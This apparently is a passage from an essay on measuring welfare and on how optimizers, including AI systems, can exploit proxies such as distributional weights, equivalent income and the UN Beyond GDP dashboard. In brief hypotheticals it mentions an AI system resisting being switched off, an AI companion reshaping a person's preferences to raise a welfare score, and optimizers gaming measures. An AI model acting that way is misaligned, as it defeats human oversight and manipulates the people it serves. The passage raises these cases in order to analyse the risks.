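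Another defence is to optimize less. In the earlier calculation, if one policy in 1,000 fools the survey, a ministry that limits its AI system to 100 policies gets an average true effect of 1.60, compared with nothing from a search of 10,000. If no policy fools the survey, the same limit lowers the average from 2.72 to 1.77. The ministry could instead let the system score all 10,000 and then choose at random from the top tenth, an approach that the AI researcher Jessica Taylor called quantilization. About 10 of those 1,000 policies would fool the survey, so the risk of picking one is 1%, and the average true effect is about 1.2. The ministry would also have to explain to the public why it chose at random instead of taking the policy with the highest score.

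Penalties for changing behaviour are a looser limit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty worked no better than stopping early.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding everything outside the target constant, or revising the target regularly and limiting how fast the optimizer can change the world between revisions. They prove that combining these methods eventually reaches the best possible state. But, as Neth objects, the designers would have to know how much people currently care about each thing, including the things left out because nobody could measure them. Using several measures at once is more practical. It would be harder for an optimizer to raise all of them without improving welfare, but anything missing from every measure would still be at risk.

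Neth's own suggestion is less demanding. A government would optimize the best proxy it has, stop when life seems to be getting worse, and look for a better one. This requires someone who can stop the process, which may be difficult if companies or officials profit from it or if an AI system resists being switched off. It also requires people to notice that life is getting worse. They probably would if clinics closed or the air became dirty, but might not if optimization had gradually lowered their expectations.

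## Whose welfare counts, for how much, and who decides

Neth's advice to stop optimizing when life seems to be getting worse leaves open whose life a government should watch. A policy that enriches shareholders may hurt clerks, and one that raises everyone's income may leave people lonelier. To call either policy an improvement, someone has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, or one part of life against another. Every aggregate measure contains such weights, even if its designers never meant to choose any.

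### How money measures weigh people

Suppose a policy gives a woman with an income of $100,000 a year a benefit she values at $500, and costs a man with an income of $1,000 a year $50. Measured in dollars, the policy has a net gain of $450. But if welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption, she gains ln(100,500 ÷ 100,000), or about 0.005, while he loses ln(1,000 ÷ 950), or about 0.05. Total welfare falls because his loss is about ten times her gain. Under this assumption, adding up dollars gives her welfare 100 times the weight of his because her income is 100 times his.

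Economists who add up dollars anyway often rely on an argument from Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks: if the winners gain more than the losers lose, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In the example, she could pay him $50 and keep $450. But the test doesn't require her to pay, and if she doesn't, he is still worse off. Likewise, in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, a transfer would restore the cognitive workers' income only if it were actually made.

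### Distributional weights in official appraisal

Officials can correct for income by multiplying each person's gain or loss by a distributional weight:

weight = (median income ÷ the person's income)^η

The exponent η sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. It is 1 if welfare is logarithmic in income. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's Green Book suggested 1.3, so an extra pound counts as £2.46 for a household on half the median income and 41p for one on twice the median. If the median in the example were $40,000, the gain of $500 would count as about $150 and the loss of $50 as about $6,000.

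The Green Book advised officials to show results with and without the weights, because η is uncertain. In the United States, a 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on appraising regulations, let agencies use weights with an η of 1.4. The Trump administration ordered it revoked in January 2025. Both countries still correct for income by applying the same value of a statistical life to rich and poor people, although the rich would pay more for safety.

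In 1978 the economist Arnold Harberger objected that distributional weights can justify enormous waste. With an η of 1.3, a pound counts almost 400 times as much for one person as for someone with 100 times their income. A government could take £300 from the richer person, lose £299 on the way and deliver £1 to the poorer one, and the appraisal would show a net benefit. Taxes and cash benefits waste far less, so a government that wants to help poor people should normally use those. This is a good reason to limit the weights. If it costs £1.50 to get £1 to a poor household through the benefits system, officials need not approve a bridge that costs £5 for every £1 the household gains. But the objection does little to justify dropping the weights where no government is going to make the transfer.

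The weights also depend on recorded income. A property owner who lives on loans against his buildings may have almost no taxable income, so an optimizer that maximizes weighted benefits could score well by sending him subsidies.

### When most income no longer comes from wages

Because wages give most households money to spend, they limit how far money measures can diverge from what most people want. Ownership of capital is much more concentrated than wage income.

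A hypothetical town has 99 workers who earn $50,000 each and one owner who receives $800,000. The town can build a clinic or a marina. Each worker would give up 1% of income for the clinic, and the owner would give up 5% for the marina, so the clinic is worth $49,500 and the marina $40,000, measured by willingness to pay. Automation then raises the town's total income by a third but cuts each worker's income to $20,000, and the owner receives the rest. Everyone would still give up the same share of income for the same project, but the clinic is now worth $19,800 and the marina about $284,000. If welfare is logarithmic in income, the clinic does about 19 times as much good as the marina both before and after automation.

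If most people came to live on payments from the state, money measures of welfare would also become circular. The amount people would pay for a clinic would depend on their benefits, which the government sets. A ministry could lower the clinic's measured value by cutting benefits, then cite the low valuation as its reason for not building it.

### Equivalent income

The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposes adjusting a person's income for the other aspects of her life, according to her own priorities. He first sets a reference level for each of these aspects, such as good health. Her equivalent income is the income that, combined with those reference levels, she would find exactly as good as her actual situation.

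The clerk who retired early and the clerk who lost her job to an AI system each receive $40,000 a year. In this example, the reference is having work if one wants it. The laid-off clerk would give up $8,000 a year to be back at work, so her equivalent income is $32,000. The retired clerk would give up nothing, so hers is $40,000. The method distinguishes them without a list of capabilities or reliance on how either clerk uses a scale from 0 to 10. The laid-off clerk's equivalent income is still $32,000 if she is cheerful by temperament and rates her life an 8.

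But the result depends on the reference. Suppose two people with the same illness each have $40,000, and one would give up $10,000 to be healthy while the other would give up $2,000. Their equivalent incomes are $30,000 and $38,000 if the reference is good health, but both are $40,000 if the reference is the illness. Fleurbaey argues for good health as the reference because we can then compare two healthy people by their incomes alone, whatever their priorities. That is reasonable but still an ethical choice, and choosing a reference for friendship or free time is harder.

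A simple sum of equivalent incomes would also favour the rich, so Fleurbaey gives extra weight to people whose equivalent income is low. An optimizer could still raise the measure by changing what people want. If an AI companion persuaded the laid-off clerk that work had never mattered to her, her equivalent income would rise by $8,000.

### What equal counting leaves out

Wellbeing surveys don't weight people by wealth, but an average rating gives no priority to people who are worse off. Suppose one policy raises 1,000 people from 8 to 8.3 on the life satisfaction scale and another raises 100 people from 2 to 4. The first adds 300 points and the second 200. Many philosophers would prefer the second policy even if each step on the scale represented the same gain in wellbeing. If we take the square root of each rating before adding up the gains, the second policy adds more, 59 points to 53.

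Wellbeing surveys directly measure only the welfare of the people they question. The ONS asks people aged 16 and over its four wellbeing questions, so if an AI tutor replaces a child's teacher, the survey reflects the effect on the child only if her parents' ratings change. It also omits people abroad who breathe smoke from a British power station's supply chain, and everyone not yet born.

### Thirty-one indicators

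The most ambitious recent attempt to cover what these measures omit is the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026). The UN Secretary-General appointed the group's 14 members, who include the economists Nora Lustig, Kaushik Basu and Joseph Stiglitz, after governments asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2026 they proposed a dashboard of 31:

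| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, violence by partners, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, homicides |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, income inequality, multidimensional poverty |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

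The dashboard includes several of the rival measures. Household income comes from the national accounts, life satisfaction from wellbeing surveys, and the share of time spent on unpaid housework and care from time-use surveys. The multidimensional poverty index follows the method of Alkire and Foster. The dashboard omits consumer surplus and the value of a statistical life. Its closest indicator for free digital services is the share of people with computer skills. A free AI doctor would change the dashboard's figures only if it made people healthier or happier.

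The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP limited the dashboard to outcomes to make it easier to interpret. It left out things that help to produce those outcomes, such as research or effective government. Measuring outcomes also makes some gaming harder, because the dashboard records whether children can read and do mathematics, not whether they are enrolled. One exception is the indicator for the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road.

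Outcomes also take time to appear and to measure. The data for several indicators are two to four years old on average, and the figures on partner violence cover only 2018. A finance minister who relied on these indicators could leave office before learning whether a policy had worked.

Each country's dashboard mostly describes life inside that country. A country could improve its air by importing goods from a more polluted one. The group wants statisticians to develop measures of such spillovers but has not yet proposed any.

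### No agreement on a headline number

A dashboard without weights cannot show whether a country is better off when incomes rise and loneliness gets worse. It also lets governments choose the weights after seeing the results. If each of the 31 indicators had an even chance of improving or worsening each year, independently of the others, at least ten would improve in more than 98 years out of 100, and a minister could publicize only those. An AI system told to improve the indicators would have to choose its own weights, and its operators might not know what they were.

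A headline number whose formula is fixed in advance would prevent this. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recommended developing a few such numbers but could not agree on any, and offered two examples instead.

The first adjusts average household disposable income for inequality, raising the figure for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it for less equal ones. The group left the formula open. One simple version multiplies income by (1 − Gini) ÷ (1 − reference Gini), where the Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has everything. Suppose automation raises average income from $30,000 to $40,000 while the Gini index rises from 0.40 to 0.55. With a reference of 0.36, the adjusted figure is about $28,100 before and after, so this indicator would show no progress even though GDP would show a boom. The adjusted figures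 depend on how much weight the designer gives to inequality.

The second illustration subtracts from the first for poor health, a dirty environment or other shortfalls, using weights that reflect what people would give up to avoid them. It resembles equivalent income, and Fleurbaey, who advised the group, co-wrote the paper it is based on. Researchers have estimated such weights for life expectancy but not yet for most other things.

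As the group describes it, a country loses points only where it falls below a benchmark, such as the median. That protects people in countries that do badly, but it offers weak protection elsewhere. If the benchmark for healthy life expectancy were 64 years, a country's healthy life expectancy could fall from 70 to 64 without penalty.

Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the report and found that the most common recommendation was to develop one or more headline indicators, though some writers feared that a single figure would defeat the purpose of moving beyond GDP. Governments have not settled the question either. Spain and Guyana led the talks that began in May 2026, and a paper summarizing more than 160 submissions followed in September. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index (United Nations, 2026). The talks resumed in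 November under Spain and Malaysia, with a plan to work towards negotiating a General Assembly resolution. Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026) writes in *Towards A New Compass of Progress* that the process may take years.

The choice could eventually affect access to cheap loans as well as reputations, because the expert group wants lenders to consider its measures when deciding which countries qualify. Governments would then have the same reason to care about the formula as they had to care about the *Doing Business* ranking.

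### What each formula rewards

Suppose two countries receive scores out of 10 for income, health and relationships. The first scores 9, 9 and 0, and the second 6, 6 and 5.

| Formula | (9, 9, 0) | (6, 6, 5) | What an optimizer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 6.00 | 5.67 | Raise whatever is cheapest to raise, even if something else falls by almost as much |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 5.65 | Look for large percentage gains, which usually means working on low scores |
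| Minimum | 0 | 5.00 | Raise the lowest score and ignore the rest |

The average ranks the first country higher, although its people have no real relationships. The other two formulas rank the second country higher. But a government that maximized the minimum in the second country would have no reason to raise income from 6 to 10 or to stop health falling from 6 to 5.

The geometric mean, which the Human Development Index has used since 2010, can imply strange trade-offs even though it looks like a sensible compromise. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $40,000 per person, an extra year of life raises the index as much as about $4,200 of extra annual income per person. Where life expectancy is 60 and income is $1,000, an extra year is worth only $59. The economist Martin Ravallion criticized the index for this in 2012. In the poorer country, an optimizer maximizing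 the index would cut a health programme that added a year to everyone's life if it could use the money to raise incomes by $60. This follows from multiplying scores together when one of them is the logarithm of income, not from any official's decision that poor people's lives should count for so little.

The range of each scale also acts as a weight. If statisticians score loneliness from 0 to 10 but in practice every country falls between 6 and 7, loneliness will hardly affect an average, however large its official weight. Stretching the scale so that 6 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 10 would make loneliness ten times as influential.

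Developers of AI systems face the same choices. Ruan and colleagues describe a benchmark that scores chatbots' answers on seven dimensions of flourishing, including faith, and combines the scores with a geometric mean so that a high score on one dimension cannot mask a low score on another. The 28 models in its first test did particularly poorly on faith, character and meaning. Because low scores affect a geometric mean most, a developer who wanted a better result would have good reason to make a chatbot talk more about faith, whether or not its users wanted that. Making faith a separate dimension probably affects the result more than the choice of formula does.

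### Return on Flourishing

Another option is to keep a simple total and forbid the worst trade-offs. In their paper on flourishing, Ruan and colleagues propose a measure called Return on Flourishing, modelled on a company's return on investment:

Return on Flourishing = change in flourishing ÷ resources used

Flourishing here is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. A second set of weights can favour disadvantaged people. Evaluators compare the change in flourishing with what would have happened otherwise.

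To be approved, a project must have a positive return, and no dimension may fall below a threshold agreed in advance. With a threshold of 4 for each score, the country with 9, 9 and 0 would fail despite its higher average. The project must also do at least as well as the feasible alternatives, without causing any affected group an unacceptable loss, and the result must hold under reasonable changes to the weights.

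Ruan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company that uses AI to redesign about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the investment pays for itself, but workers report less autonomy, security and meaning. The redesign would be a success by the standards of an ordinary business case. Under Return on Flourishing, the company would have to change the design, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains, and test it again before extending it.

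The thresholds are the main constraint on an optimizer in this example, but they still allow trade-offs between scores above them. An optimizer would choose scores of 10, 10 and 4 over 7, 7 and 7, so it would tend to keep people just above the threshold in whatever was expensive to improve. Dividing by cost creates a separate problem. An app that costs £1,000 and adds 10 units of flourishing has twice the return of a £1 million mental health programme that adds 5,000, so an optimizer told to maximize the ratio would fund only the app.

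Ruan and colleagues warn that their measure is not a ready-made reward function for AI. They have not calibrated the weights or tested the measure in a trial. But they also suggest adding flourishing to the objectives of AI systems alongside profit or output, and letting it dominate as goods become abundant. These positions are compatible only if someone tests the measure first, and the experiments on reward models suggest that even a well-tested measure can fail when a system optimizes it hard enough.

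### Experts, voters or individual preferences

Statisticians sometimes try to avoid choosing weights by deriving them from patterns in the data. A common technique, principal components analysis, gives most weight to indicators that vary together. Given three indicators of wealth and one of loneliness, this technique would probably give wealth most of the weight, although nothing in the data shows that wealth matters more. Equal weights are easier to explain, but the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls them essentially arbitrary.

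Experts can at least see what a formula implies, while few voters would notice that an index valued a year of life in a poor country at $59. But economists have no special knowledge of how bad loneliness is compared with a pay cut, and these 14 experts failed to agree.

Public votes or consultations have a better claim to legitimacy, since citizens have to live with the result. The expert group cautions that consultations are sensitive to how organizers frame the questions and whom they hear from. It also argues that concentrated wealth limits ordinary people's say, so politics might still give richer people more weight even if a society's statistics stopped doing so.

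The weights in an index also depend on the voting rule. Suppose five residents think health should have 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the weight in a local index. The average and the median are both 40%. If the last resident says 100% instead of 60%, the average rises to 48%, closer to what he wants, so averaging can give residents a reason to exaggerate. The median stays at 40% whatever he says above that, which makes it less vulnerable to exaggeration.

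Weights can also come from people's own priorities. For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked thousands of Americans to choose between pairs of situations that differed in a few of 136 aspects of life. Respondents gave high weight to health, security, freedom and their family's wellbeing. Researchers can instead estimate how strongly income, health and friendship each predict life satisfaction and use the results as weights. Both methods share the weaknesses of the choices or reports they rely on, which can reflect preferences that a product has shaped.

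A person's priorities are good evidence of how much of her income she would trade for better health, but not of how much her health should count relative to a stranger's. Individual preferences therefore seem the best source of weights for the parts of one person's welfare, such as income and health. How much weight each person's welfare gets relative to other people's is a political decision, which voters can fairly make only if experts first show them what each option would imply.

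### What wellbeing budgets have changed

Several governments already publish wellbeing indicators, and some use them in their budgets. Persuading governments to use the indicators in policy and budgeting is harder than collecting the data, and Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari found it to be the core challenge. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes that earlier efforts had limited political traction, and argues that such efforts last when they become part of routine government work.

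New Zealand's 2019 Wellbeing Budget is the best-known example. Ministers had to explain how their spending proposals would improve wellbeing, and the government put NZ$1.9 billion into mental health. A public inquiry had called for a large expansion of mental health services the year before, so the government might have spent the money without the new method. The government elected in 2023 stopped calling its budgets wellbeing budgets.

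Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, credit their own frameworks with influencing policy. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, they report that Iceland used 39 indicators to inform policy and extended parental leave to 12 months. They say Scotland's framework led to policies including a payment to reduce child poverty and a box of essentials for every newborn. But they are defending their own records and don't compare these results with what would have happened otherwise. Scotland began giving out the boxes nationally in 2017, five years before it first published the Wellbeing Economy Monitor that they describe. It already had an older performance framework, but Finland began giving families such boxes in the 1930s without one.

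A decision in Wales is better evidence that such a framework can matter. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the wellbeing of future generations and created a commissioner with a duty to speak for them, since they cannot answer a survey, pay for anything or vote. The commissioner opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and in 2019 the First Minister cancelled it, citing its cost and environmental damage. The cost alone might have been enough to stop it.
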